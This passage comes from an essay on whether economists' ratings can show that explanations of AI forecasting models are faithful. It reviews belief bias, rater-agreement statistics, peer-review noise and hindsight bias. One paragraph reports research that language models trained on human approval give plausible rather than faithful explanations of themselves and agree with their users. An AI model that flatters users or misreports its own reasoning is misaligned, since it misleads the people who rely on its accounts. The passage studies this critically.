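Han and colleagues also conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence for this is much weaker, since only one of the four relevant differences was significant. They kept only lay participants who had misclassified all four images, which is a strange filter, because somebody who guesses does so only once in sixteen tries. Nor does the experiment prove that doctors ignore faithfulness. When the heat map was in the right place, a high F-score raised their trust by 0.82 points, and a larger study might have found this significant. (The paper gives the corrected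 threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is 0.0014, and its asterisks fit the second figure.)

The stimuli were artificial, and they made the task too easy by showing the doctors a measure of faithfulness, which economists rating an explanation normally don't have. The doctors still gave it little weight. But they were deciding whether to recommend a model, and an economist asked directly whether an explanation describes the model might be more careful.

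### Raters prefer explanations that match their beliefs

Psychologists have found a similar effect in research on logic, called *belief bias*: people tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion instead of by its logic. For example, from "all birds are animals" and "no animal can fly" it follows that no bird can fly. People call this argument invalid more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) shows that belief bias can change which explanation method appears to be better.

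The researchers asked 123 online workers to predict how models would answer questions about a short text. Some participants saw the ten words that had most influenced the model, as calculated by either plain gradients or integrated gradients. One of the models usually answered correctly. The researchers had trained another to follow a silly rule: find the last word of the question in the text and give that as the answer.

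Without explanations, participants predicted the silly model's answer only 16% of the time and gave the true answer 48% of the time, although they saw the model's answer after every question. Both kinds of explanation helped a great deal. For the good model, participants predicted 84% of answers correctly with integrated gradients and 79% with plain gradients. For the silly model the order reversed, with 58% for integrated gradients and 69% for plain gradients. A researcher who had tested only the good model would have chosen the method that was worse at revealing unexpected behaviour.

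These participants were making predictions, so belief bias can also affect tests with right and wrong answers. An inflation model that behaves as economists expect has the same drawback as the good model here, because economists can often predict its forecasts from what they know about inflation, regardless of how good the explanation is.

People can rate an explanation as helpful even when it does not describe the model's computation. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had people highlight the words that justified an answer, then showed these highlights to 136 other participants as explanations of an AI's answers. The participants found them more helpful than highlights calculated from the model. The human highlights could not have described the model's computation, because the people who made them had only the text, the question and the answer. Pafla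 and colleagues suggest that participants compare the highlights with their own sense of what is relevant, a danger they call "explanation confirmation bias".

Participants who were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the AI more did worse at judging its answers. The AI was wrong half the time by design, which gave distrustful participants an advantage, so this correlation may not hold for a more accurate system.

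Lay people sometimes state this preference openly. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), 135 of 698 participants said they chose between explanations based on whether each mentioned a factor they already considered important or unnecessary. One participant wrote "Income matters" about a loan decision. Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who classified news articles with an AI's help became more confident even when the AI's prediction differed from the reference label.

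Professional knowledge does not remove the effect. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) studied 153 experts from the German real estate industry. The experts estimated how much a flat's location, a balcony and the local share of Green voters added to its price per square metre. Some then saw a model's price predictions with Shapley-based attributions, and all gave their estimates again.

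The experts who had seen attributions moved their estimates towards them, but moved further when the attribution had the same sign as their earlier estimate. Such attributions received a weight of about 0.47 in the new estimate, compared with about 0.30 for those with the opposite sign. The gap was much wider when experts had been confident beforehand, at 0.45 against 0.15, and was not significant when they had been unsure. The study measured changes in belief, and ratings might behave differently, but it suggests that economists will be least receptive to surprising explanations on the subjects they feel surest about.

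The same experiment also shows that experts can learn a model's patterns from its explanations, which is a problem for a panel that reads many of them. In the model's data from Frankfurt and Cologne, districts with few Green voters had lower prices. Experts who had seen this pattern in the attributions later valued a flat in such a district of Chemnitz, a very different market, at an average of €3,140 per square metre, compared with €4,752 among experts who had received no help. Raters who learn a model's patterns this way will find its later explanations more natural, even if the patterns are misleading.

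It can be rational to favour explanations that agree with one's beliefs. MacCoun (1998) notes in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* that some biased readings of evidence are defensible. Someone with good grounds for a belief may reasonably suspect that a contrary study contains a mistake. An economist may likewise have good grounds to doubt that hotel prices drive inflation. But an attribution to hotel prices is a claim about the model rather than the economy, so those grounds count against it only if the model has learned the economy correctly.

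### The Financial Brain Scan as an economic case

Chen and colleagues' *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* comes closest to an economic test, although no economists rated its explanations. Its SAE labels all come from a preset list of 46 economic topics, so an economist who found them sensible would mostly be judging the list.

For example, Chen and colleagues used one feature to represent risk aversion, which in economics means preferring a certain payoff to a gamble with the same average payoff. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, describes the feature more loosely as "avoidance and caution in various contexts". When the researchers strengthened it, the model became steadily more likely to choose government bonds over a stock fund, so the economic label is useful. But the label could mislead an economist into expecting the feature to stay inactive in a text about a cautious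 driver.

The researchers tested their labels by strengthening the features for one topic at a time and asking the model, always in the same words, for three concepts from finance or economics. Strengthening the features for derivatives led the model to produce words such as "option" and "straddle", while strengthening those for corporate governance led to "board" and "succession". This is evidence that the features influence the model's output in the way their labels suggest, which a panel's opinion of the labels could not show.

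To compare the model's own account with its internal workings, Chen and colleagues had it read news articles, forecast economic variables, and choose the relevant topics from the list, giving them weights that added up to 100. They also calculated each feature's contribution to the forecast by multiplying how active the feature was by how sensitive the forecast was to it. They correlated the two sets of numbers across the 46 topics. The agreement was substantial for some variables, but the correlation was not statistically significant for four: the Treasury bill rate, the rate on top-rated corporate bonds, residential investment, and state and local government consumption.

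For the corporate bond rate, the largest internal contributions came from financial markets (31%) and macroeconomics (28%). Economists would find this division reasonable, but they would probably accept several others too, so their approval could not show which one was right. These contributions are approximate and depend on the labels. The comparison also uses averages over the whole period, so it does not show how well the model explained any single forecast.

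The "flight-to-safety" story for the mistaken Treasury bill forecast shows more directly what an economist can and cannot see. A hurried rater might approve it, because many economists would themselves cite the rush into Treasury bills. A careful rater would notice, without knowing anything about the model, that the rush should have lowered the rate.

After the researchers strengthened the quantitative easing feature, the model gave a coherent explanation, which a panel would surely rate higher. But quantitative easing means that a central bank buys bonds, and the new explanation mentions rate cuts, not bond purchases. If the feature's label is right, even this sensible explanation leaves out the concept the researchers used to change the forecast.

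Economists' approval may be especially weak evidence that a language model's explanation is faithful, because developers train these models to give answers that people like. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that this training favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users, which makes an explanation more likely to match what the user already believes. A central bank that selected or trained its models using economists' ratings of their explanations would strengthen the same tendency.

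Models' explanations of their own behaviour contain some information about the models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, on average, these explanations help others predict what a model will do. However, about 7% of the explanations from frontier models, and about 15% of those from two small models, led every predictor to the wrong answer. Comparing the predictions with the model's behaviour revealed these cases.

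### How much approval should change one's mind

Suppose half of a set of explanations are true of the model, and the other half are false but economically sensible. Economists accept 80% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones. These rates are invented, but they describe raters who respond mainly to whether an explanation makes economic sense. The probability that an accepted explanation is true is then

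$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.8\times 0.5+0.7\times 0.5}\approx 0.53$$

Before the economists rated an explanation, the probability that it was true was 50%. Their approval raises this to about 53%, although they accepted 80% of true explanations, which sounds impressive when reported alone. Rejection is somewhat more informative. The economists rejected 20% of true explanations and 30% of false ones, so a rejected explanation is true with a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 40%.

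The result depends heavily on what the false explanations are like. If they were absurd and economists accepted only 10% of them, their approval would raise the probability to 0.8/0.9, or 89%. The economists would look like excellent judges of faithfulness, even though they would be no better at telling whether a sensible explanation is true of the model.

An economist's approval can even make an explanation less likely to be true. Suppose the model has learned something spurious, so the true explanations seem odd and economists accept only 20% of them, while accepting 70% of the sensible false ones. If half the explanations are true, an accepted one has a 22% chance of being true (0.2/0.9). Approval is most misleading in such cases, which is also when the bank most needs to know what the model is doing.

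### Errors that only an economist would notice

Supporters of expert review can reply that economists catch mistakes that automatic metrics miss, such as the hotel price entered in cents. An economist would question that price at once. A perturbation test would confirm the attribution, because the forecast does fall by 1.5 points when hotel prices return to normal, and its score would not reveal the error.

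Some evidence for this comes from medicine. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on x-rays with the help of an AI. Their accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when they also saw which regions had influenced the AI. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. But the radiologists could check the highlighted region of the x-ray for a lesion, while economists who read an explanation of a forecast of next year's inflation have nothing comparable to look at.

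Experts also search for errors selectively. In *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977), 75 journal reviewers judged manuscripts that described the same procedure but reported different results. They were strongly biased against results that contradicted their theoretical views. The manuscript also contained an accidental typographical mistake that affected its content. According to MacCoun, reviewers who disliked the results were significantly more likely to notice it. Economists would probably examine the hotel attribution just as closely and accept the one that swapped energy and wages with little scrutiny. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge research in which explanations failed to reveal that a model relied on spurious correlations, so an expert's alertness does not help if the explanation leaves out the suspicious input.

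An explanation that seems odd to experts is sometimes a discovery. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) separates understanding a model from understanding what it models, and describes a neural network that recognised type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Medical theory centres on the beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best version of the network relied on other cell types and on nerve structures instead. A panel that rated the explanation by its agreement with theory would have marked it down, but the researchers used it as a source of hypotheses about the disease and tested some of them statistically.

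When economists reject an explanation, the error may be in the explanation, the model or its data, or the economists' own beliefs. In the hotel case, the bank can set hotel prices to their normal level and run the model again. If the forecast stays at 5.5%, the attribution was false. If it falls to 4.0%, the attribution was right and the bank should check the data. If the data are also correct, the economists have a reason to look more closely at hotel prices.

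## Agreement between raters, and how far economists agree

Before a central bank relies on one economist's judgement of an explanation, it needs to know how often economists disagree. *Inter-rater agreement* is the extent to which different raters give the same item the same score. The obvious measure is the share of items on which two raters agree, but this share can be high even when they agree barely more often than they would by chance.

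### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two economists each accept or reject the same 100 explanations, and they agree on 84. Both accept 80, both reject 4, and the 16 disagreements split evenly, so each economist accepts 88 and rejects 12. If they had accepted explanations at random at this rate, both would have accepted 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of them and both would have rejected 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement on 78.9%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

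$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.789)/(1 − 0.789) = 0.24.

Now suppose that both economists accept 42 explanations and both reject another 42, with the 16 disagreements again split evenly. Raw agreement is still 84%, but each economist accepts half the explanations, so chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.68.

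The difference comes from the rejections. In the first case, each economist rejects 12 explanations, but the two share only 4 of those rejections. In the second, each rejects 50 and they share 42. A bank that asks economists to find bad explanations cares mostly about the rejections, so the 84% agreement figure would mislead it in the first case.

Kappa also depends on which explanations the raters see. If the two economists in the first case also read 50 absurd explanations and both rejected them all, kappa would rise from 0.24 to 0.78, although their judgements of the original 100 would be the same. Comparing kappas from studies that used different explanations is therefore risky.

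On a five-point scale, basic kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as just as different as a 1 and a 5. *Weighted* kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that received score $i$ from one rater and $j$ from the other, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty, which is $|i-j|$ in the linear version and $(i-j)^2$ in the quadratic one.

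The choice of weights in kappa can change how strong the agreement between raters appears. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and differed by one point on two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. Agreement on one more mechanism would have raised the quadratic figure to 0.87. The researchers had committed to quadratic weights before they compared the ratings, so they could not choose the weighting that gave the highest kappa afterwards.

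### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa needs two raters who have both rated everything. A panel of economists usually has more members, some of whom skip explanations. *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of raters, and for incomplete ratings:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same explanation and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. In the two examples above alpha is 0.25 and 0.68, almost the same as kappa. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. A negative value means that the raters disagree more than they would by chance.

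*When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) gives the usual reading of these values, in which agreement is high above 0.8, moderate from 0.67 to 0.8 and low below 0.67. In its own study, experts rated explanations of an image classifier's decisions. They agreed moderately about sparrows and considerably less about blackbirds, so agreement may vary even within one study.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is meant for numerical scales. It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the explanations:

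$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_E}{\sigma^2_E+\sigma^2_R+\sigma^2_\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2_E$ is the variance between explanations, $\sigma^2_R$ the variance that arises because some raters are more generous than others, and $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ everything else.

Suppose economist A gives a 4 to the correct attribution of the 4% inflation forecast, a 5 to the version that swaps energy and wages, and a 2 to the attribution that blames hotel prices. Economist B gives 3, 4 and 1. The correlation between their ratings is 1, but the ICC is 0.82, because B is always one point stricter. Researchers who care only about the order can leave $\sigma^2_R$ out of the formula, which raises the ICC to 1.

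An ICC can be low because the raters are erratic or because the items hardly differ. In a small sample, it can even be negative. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated the quality of AI-written analyses of lung cancer data, and the ICC for a single rating was −0.15. The experts' ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, while the two kinds of AI agent differed by only 0.39. The ratings were too noisy for the study to establish which kind of agent was better.

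### Referees, and what averaging can achieve

The best evidence on how far economists agree when they judge each other's reasoning comes from academic journals. In *Referee Recommendations*, Welch (2014) analysed recommendations at eight prominent economics and finance journals and at a finance conference where a known algorithm matched referees to papers. The referee-specific part of a recommendation was about twice as important as the part that referees had in common. Referees behaved similarly across the journals and the conference.

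If "important" means share of the variance, two referees' recommendations should correlate at about one third. Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer (2017), in *How to Write an Effective Referee Report*, report from Welch's study that the correlation at a major finance conference was 0.28. At the journals, a referee was only marginally more likely to recommend a revision if another referee had done so. They also cite similar findings from 823 submissions to a psychology journal, so economists are probably not unusual. Siemroth (2024), in *Economics peer review*, likewise calls peer review outcomes in economics noisy and unpredictable.

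Referees could agree with each other more or less than economists who rate explanations, because the tasks differ. One former editor told Berk and colleagues that most papers he received were correct, so his decision often depended on how interesting and new they were, which is partly a matter of taste. Referees also have a motive to present small blemishes as serious flaws, because this makes them look clever to the editor. Economists who rate explanations for a central bank have less reason to do so. However, referees spend far more time on a paper than anyone would spend on a feature attribution, and they have to justify their opinion in writing, which could make them agree more.

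A bank can compensate for low agreement by averaging several raters, because errors that differ from rater to rater partly cancel. If $r$ is the correlation between two single raters, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters follows from the *Spearman–Brown formula*:

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r$ = 0.28, the average ratings of two panels of three raters judging the same papers would have a correlation of 0.84/1.56 = 0.54. With ten raters per panel the correlation would be 0.795, so it takes eleven to pass 0.8, while few journals ask more than three or four referees.

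The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. Eleven economists who learned the same theory from the same textbooks will share some mistakes, and averaging their ratings doesn't remove those. Shared mistakes even raise the reliability that the formula gives, because they make the ratings more similar.

Averaging also explains how the same ratings can seem both reliable and unreliable. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2022), doctors assessed two kinds of explanation for software that finds polyps. The ICC for the average of all the doctors was 0.794, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.049. The ICC is much higher because it describes the panel's mean rating and gives partial credit for near misses. Fleiss' kappa counts only exact matches between individual doctors, which were hardly more common than expected by chance.

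### Economic texts and company valuations

Reading news articles for economic content is closer to judging an explanation than refereeing is. The economic policy uncertainty index counts newspaper articles that contain at least one keyword for each of three topics, the economy, policy and uncertainty. Baker and colleagues, who created the index, checked it by having people read articles and decide whether they concerned uncertainty about economic policy. Keith, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) re-examined these labels in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* and found that only 16% of the articles had more than one reader. For those articles, readers agreed 80% of the time and alpha was 0.60.

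Keith and colleagues then asked ten professional analysts and PhD students to label 37 of the articles again, with about five readers for each. Alpha was 0.21 on the 19 articles where the original readers had been unanimous and 0.27 on the 18 where they had disagreed. Raw agreement was 68% and 65% respectively, but chance alone would have produced about 59% on the unanimous articles, because the new readers answered "no" to 71% of the questions about them. The new readers' instructions were much shorter than the original guide, which had 17 pages of difficult cases, and this may be one reason they agreed less than the original readers.

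But when Baker and colleagues combined the original labels into a quarterly index, it had a correlation of 0.86 with the keyword index. Each quarter contains many articles, so errors in single labels partly cancel. Economists' ratings could likewise be too noisy to judge a single explanation but accurate enough to show that one explanation method does better than another over several hundred cases.

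Experts with long training and detailed rules can also disagree. In *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora*, Schmidt, Lange and colleagues (2025) had three trained annotators with knowledge of the field look for inflation narratives in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. They defined a narrative as a causal claim that links two events, such as a larger money supply causing property prices to rise. An AI model's written justification for an inflation forecast consists largely of such claims. The researchers revised their codebook several times and made it detailed enough to count "inflation is on the rise" as an event but not "high prices". The annotators still reached "notably different results".

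Schmidt and colleagues therefore judged GPT-4o against the experts' consensus, but also took into account how far each expert had deviated from it. This is sensible because a model that differs from the consensus as much as the experts regularly do has not necessarily made more mistakes than they have.

Financial analysts disagree about numbers as well as texts. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, collected 137 spreadsheets in which professionals had valued 65 companies, with two or three independent valuations of each. They treated one analyst's spreadsheet as the answer key and marked another's against it on up to nine quantities. Across 108 such comparisons, the median analyst matched the key on a third of the quantities. When the researchers made the tolerance for every match four times as wide, a third of the comparisons still scored below 0.70.

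The table gives the share of comparisons within the tolerance. The risk-free rate is the return on a safe investment such as a government bond, and the equity risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares. Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the market. Terminal growth is the growth rate the analyst assumes after the forecast period. The cost of capital is the return a company's investors require, and analysts use it to convert future cash flows into a present value.

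| Quantity | Standard tolerance | Three times the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% |
| Equity risk premium | 42% | 81% |
| Tax rate | 32% | 66% |
| Beta | 27% | 67% |
| Terminal growth | 27% | 47% |
| Share price implied by the model | 24% | 53% |
| Cost of capital | 13% | 56% |

Analysts agree most about the risk-free rate, which they can look up, and least about the cost of capital, which they have to construct from several of the other quantities. Differences in those quantities can add up, which explains part of the pattern. The standard tolerance of half a percentage point is also strict. But two analysts of the same company typically differed by about 1.5 points on the cost of capital, which is enough to matter in practice. A company whose cash flow grows by 2% a year forever is worth 16.7 times next year's cash flow at a cost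 of capital of 8%, but only 13.3 times at 9.5%.

In the 14 comparisons of share prices based on the same year's data, no two analysts came within 10% of each other. Some of the other spreadsheets used data from different years, but that does not explain the disagreement.

Analysts can have expertise and still disagree. Lu and colleagues also had 55 people build valuations and marked these partly against the range of values found in professional practice. Senior analysts scored 88.3 out of 100 on average, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The ranges come from professionals, which gives experienced people an advantage, and the scores do not measure whose valuations later turned out to be right. They do suggest that experts can agree on what is reasonable without agreeing on a single answer. Economists who rate explanations may similarly agree that attributing two points to hotel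 prices is odd, but disagree on whether wages should get 0.5 or 0.8.

### Agreement about AI explanations

Studies of AI explanations have found even less agreement. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) developed a method that explains the decisions of automatic control systems, such as why a greenhouse switches on its heating before the temperature has fallen. Four control engineers, two psychologists and a mathematician rated the explanations on five-point scales. Alpha was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy. The experts agreed least about accuracy, which sounds like the most factual of the three. All three figures are low by the usual thresholds, although Naagarajan and colleagues call the one for clarity moderate. They also cite an earlier study of medical AI in which alpha ranged from −0.08 to 0.31 across groups of experts.

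In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) studied explanations closer to the labels of SAE features. Their system answers questions about the parts of small neural networks, such as which parts respond to smiling faces. Nine people, from beginners to experts, rated its answers about a network that generates faces, and nine rated its answers about an image classifier. The ICC for a single rater, averaged over seven qualities such as coherence and usefulness, was 0.066 for the face generator and 0.060 for the classifier. For the average of nine raters, it was 0.377 and 0.353, and alpha was close to zero.

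Raters gave faithfulness, one of the seven qualities, an average of just over 4 out of 5 for both networks, but the ICC was about 0.06. One person's rating of an explanation therefore barely predicted another's, even though the averages suggest that the explanations were faithful. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 63 raters would be needed at that ICC for a reliability of 0.8.

The raters may have disagreed partly because the explanations were nearly equal in quality. One system wrote them all from the same kind of statistics, and more than 94% of its answers passed an automatic fact check. Even so, nobody could use these ratings to pick out the better explanations. Detection scores had the same problem when Van der Ben and colleagues drew new samples of text.

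Chouman and colleagues defend their ratings by pointing out that two raters' scores were within one point of each other 78% of the time for the first network and 76% for the second. Random answers would produce similar agreement. If the raters ignored the explanations and each chose a 5 with a probability of 35%, a 4 with 40%, a 3 with 20% and a 2 with 5%, their scores would average 4.05, match 32.5% of the time and be within one point of each other 78.5% of the time. The actual figures for the first network were 4.01, 32.1% and 78.4%.

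### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree because they use the scale differently. Economist B in the earlier example was one point stricter than A but would have ranked the three attributions in the same order. Welch found that some referees were more generous than others regardless of the paper. In Chouman and colleagues' study, experts' scores were 0.41 points lower than beginners' for one network and 0.65 points lower for the other. If everybody has rated the same explanations, a researcher can easily correct for this by subtracting each rater's average from their scores.

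Economists can also apply different criteria. Suppose economist C wants explanations that help to find mistakes in the data. C gives a 3 to the correct attribution, a 3 to the swapped one and a 5 to the hotel attribution, which exposes a price entered in cents. The correlation between C's ratings and A's is −0.94, although both economists are competent and careful. Subtracting each economist's average would not remove the disagreement, and the mean of their ratings would describe neither opinion. Naagarajan and colleagues suspect that their engineers differed in a similar way, with theorists wanting mathematical rigour and practitioners wanting to know what to do next.

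Finally, raters may disagree because the item itself is ambiguous. Keith and colleagues quote an example in which fear of a war in Iraq has pushed up the price of oil. Under the original guide, this counts as uncertainty about economic policy, but a reader could reasonably say that war is not economic policy. If economists disagree about such a case, neither side has made a mistake, and their disagreement is useful information. An explanation of an inflation forecast is similarly ambiguous if it cites "expectations" without saying whether they are those of households or financial markets.

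Keith and colleagues present preliminary evidence that ambiguity is the cause, though this is hard to prove. Their new readers matched the original labels 70% of the time on articles where the original readers had been unanimous, and 50% of the time on the others. But most of the other articles had just two original readers, who had given opposite answers. Any new answer matches exactly one of them, so the second figure has to be close to 50% whatever the new readers think. Agreement among the new readers is a fairer comparison. They were unanimous on 37% of the articles in the first group and 28% in the second, a small difference for so few articles.

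Asking the same economists to rate some explanations again would help to separate these causes. An economist who gives the same unusual rating twice probably has different standards from the other raters, while one who changes the rating may have been careless or found the explanation ambiguous.

### Whether raters agree on the order

Researchers often defend low agreement by arguing that some raters are stricter than others but that they agree on which explanations are better. If this were true, a bank could ignore the absolute scores and rely on the ranking.

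The evidence suggests that economists agree only weakly when they judge papers. Welch found that referees differed in generosity and often disagreed about how to rank papers. The correlation of 0.28 also suggests disagreement about ranking, because a constant difference in strictness does not lower a correlation.

For AI explanations, Chouman and colleagues argue that their low ICC reflects differences in strictness between experts and beginners. Yet even if such differences made up half of all the variance, removing them would only raise an ICC of 0.06 to 0.12. They also report Kendall's $W$, which measures whether several raters produce the same ranking and runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.26 for one network and 0.083 for the other. One can convert $W$ into the average rank correlation between two of the $m$ raters:

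$$\bar r=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

With nine raters this gives 0.17 and −0.03, so the raters agreed little or not at all on the order. The rankings also compare qualities, such as whether the explanations were more coherent than useful, so they do not show whether raters agreed on which explanation was better.

Naagarajan and colleagues have a better argument, because they asked experts to compare explanations directly. The experts preferred the new method to two standard ones in 62 to 71% of the comparisons, depending on the question. This is evidence that the group favoured the new method, but it does not show that individual experts agreed with each other. If each expert independently has a 71% chance of preferring the new method, two experts will make the same choice 0.71² + 0.29² = 59% of the time. If the chance is 62%, they will agree 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random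 choices. Agreement would be higher if the experts favoured the standard methods in the same cases, but the percentages alone are not enough to establish this.

The questions also suited the new method. One question was which explanation better accounted for the timing of an action, and Naagarajan and colleagues had designed their method to explain timing because the standard ones do not. Asking economists whether an attribution or a paragraph of prose adds up more exactly to the forecast would suit the attribution in the same way.

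### Agreement without validity

Researchers can try to raise agreement by training the raters or asking narrower questions. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, reports that expert educators disagreed about which explanations of student performance models they could trust. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), a paper from the same project, used narrow yes-or-no questions about whether an explanation followed its instructions, such as whether it used the model's prediction correctly. Such questions leave less room for taste than a question about trust, but kappa was still only 0.52, below the study's average, on whether the explanation used the content and structure of the course.

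Training makes raters apply the same rule, but the rule may be a bad one. Suppose a central bank teaches its economists to accept an attribution if the contributions add up and have the signs that theory predicts. They will then unanimously accept the attribution that swaps energy and wages, because it passes both tests even though it misdescribes the model.

Members of a profession can also agree without any workshop, because they hold similar beliefs. Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey in which experts explained the recent surge in inflation mainly by strong demand, including government spending and loose monetary policy. Households and managers gave more varied explanations, often involving supply problems or political mismanagement. A panel of economists might therefore agree on an explanation based on demand even if the model had not used demand to make its forecast.

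Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested for one such shared influence. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries, most of them academics with a doctorate, how far they agreed with 15 statements by prominent economists. Everyone read the same statements, but for each one participants were randomly shown a mainstream economist's name, the name of someone less mainstream or outside the mainstream, or no name.

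When Javdani and Chang replaced a mainstream name with a less mainstream one, agreement with the statement fell by 22% of a standard deviation on average. When they removed the name, it fell by 35% of a standard deviation. The first effect appeared for 12 of the 15 statements and the second for all 15. But 82% of the participants said that people should judge a statement only by its content. The influence of a less mainstream name was about 40% smaller among women than among men.

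It can be reasonable to trust a statement more when its source has a good record. In an earlier version of the study, Javdani and Chang (2019) tried to distinguish such trust from bias. If a name carried real information, economists should have felt less confident without it, and specialists should have needed it less than others did. They found neither. The effect also varied considerably with political orientation, which suggests that it did not depend only on the sources' records. These tests are indirect, since people do not always report their own confidence accurately, but they make it harder to explain the whole effect as reasonable trust.

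A shared bias of this kind can even increase agreement. Suppose economists' ratings of explanations have a correlation of $r$ = 0.28, and a researcher attaches the name of a respected institution to a random half of the explanations. If the name raises everybody's rating by $\delta$ standard deviations, the correlation becomes

$$r'=\frac{r+\delta^2/4}{1+\delta^2/4}$$

With $\delta$ = 0.35, the size of the effect of removing a name in the experiment, the correlation between raters rises only to 0.30. If the name raised ratings by a full standard deviation, the correlation would be 0.42, and by the Spearman–Brown formula a reliability of 0.8 would then require six raters instead of eleven. The panel would look more reliable because the raters were all responding to the name.

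## Hindsight bias when experts review explanations

Economists who review an old forecast all know what happened next. *Hindsight bias* is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after they learn it. A central bank usually assesses a model on past episodes, and the economists on its panel remember those episodes.

*Hindsight Bias* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007), an overview of the research, describes several forms of the bias. One is a distortion of memory. People who had estimated the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then learned that it is 300 metres, remembered their estimates as closer to 300 than they had been. People may also come to see an outcome as inevitable, or as foreseeable, meaning that someone could have predicted it. They can make one of these judgements without the other, as in a study cited by Blank and colleagues, where people saw the outcome of Leipzig's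 candidacy for the Olympics as inevitable but unforeseeable. An economist who sees the 2008 financial crisis this way will judge a model less harshly for failing to predict it than a colleague who thinks the crisis was foreseeable.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The founding experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975 and are reprinted in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each event had four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the description alone. Four other groups read the same description plus a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. For three of these groups, the sentence was false.

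Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34%, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons across the events, readers gave an outcome a higher probability when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told roughly doubled the odds they gave it, and the effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

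Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed important to them. The description mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students rated the relevance of this fact at 4.3 when they knew no outcome, 5.8 when they believed the British had won and 4.1 when they believed the Gurkhas had.

Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their probabilities were still 9.2 points above those of students who had not known it. Others guessed how students without this knowledge had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8.

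Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The failures make the size of the effect in his design less certain, but the bias itself has much broader support. Blank and colleagues counted more than 150 articles and chapters on it by 2007, in fields including medical diagnosis and court cases.

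Changing a probability after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has already seen four wars exactly like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, the judge can reasonably raise the probability of a Gurkha victory from 50%, to 60% if he uses the simple share of wins. This increase is about as large as the average effect in the experiment, so a higher probability does not by itself prove a bias. The stronger evidence comes from the students who had to say what they or others would have thought without knowing the outcome. They should have given the lower probability, whatever they had learned from the outcome.

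### Judging a decision by its result

*Outcome bias* means judging the quality of a decision or an argument by how things turned out. Unlike hindsight bias, it can occur even when everybody knows exactly how probable the outcome was.

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told people the probabilities of the outcomes. In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart disease could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. Twenty students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, decisions with good results scored 0.70 points higher.

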